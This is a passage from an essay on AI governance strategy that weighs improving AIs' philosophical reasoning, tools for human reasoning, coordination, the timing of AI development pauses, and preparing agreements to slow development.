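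People can also try to improve the AIs' own philosophy. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* describes three ways to do this: preparing AIs to reason well about difficult philosophical subjects in general, improving how they reason about a few especially important topics, such as decision theory, and steering them directly towards particular views. General preparation would achieve the most if it worked, but it seems technically hardest. Steering seems easiest, but it would achieve the least and carries the greatest danger of lock-in, since it depends on the developers having chosen the right view.

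Forethought favours tools that would help people reason, including assistants that check claims as people make them, better forecasters and tutors for politicians. Having them even a few months earlier could matter if AI is advancing very quickly. Some of the work is mundane, such as the slow process of changing the procurement and security rules that often stop civil servants who handle sensitive information from using the best models. The tools would help with factual and strategic questions even if they were poor at philosophy. Dai treats improving AIs' philosophy as a fallback in case an AI pause proves impossible, partly because the AIs might only seem to improve.

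Coordination doesn't depend on AIs being good at philosophy, or on anyone knowing which problems will come up. Christiano said in 2017 that he would like many more people to work on coordination, but he still thought alignment was probably the better choice, especially for him, because he was better suited to it. An individual can reasonably choose on these grounds even if the field should shift towards coordination.

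People who want to slow AI down disagree about when to do it. A participant in a discussion with Dai thought a pause might be ten times as useful once AIs could help with the problems people were pausing to solve. Dai asked why there could be only one pause. An early pause could set a precedent for a later one and create the means of enforcing it. People could also use the early pause to make the next AIs better at philosophy, and so more helpful during the later one.

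Suppose a year's pause now is worth 1 and a year's pause later is worth 10, but the later one has only a 30 per cent chance of happening. If pausing now raises that chance to 45 per cent, the early pause is worth 2.5 in total, of which 1.5 comes from making the later pause more likely. But if the early pause uses up public patience and lowers the chance to 15 per cent, it does more harm than good. Dai accepted that if people have the will for only one short pause, it is unclear when they should take it.

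*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes", which means making sure that people can slow AI development if stronger evidence shows that they need to. This would involve preparing agreements and ways to verify them before anyone decides to use them. People could support this work without accepting Dai's view of philosophy, since they might need the brakes for ordinary alignment failures too. But a slowdown triggered only by evidence of danger may not help with a philosophical mistake, because an AI can make a terrible bargain without anything appearing to go wrong. To cover such cases, an agreement would also have to delay irreversible decisions that look safe.
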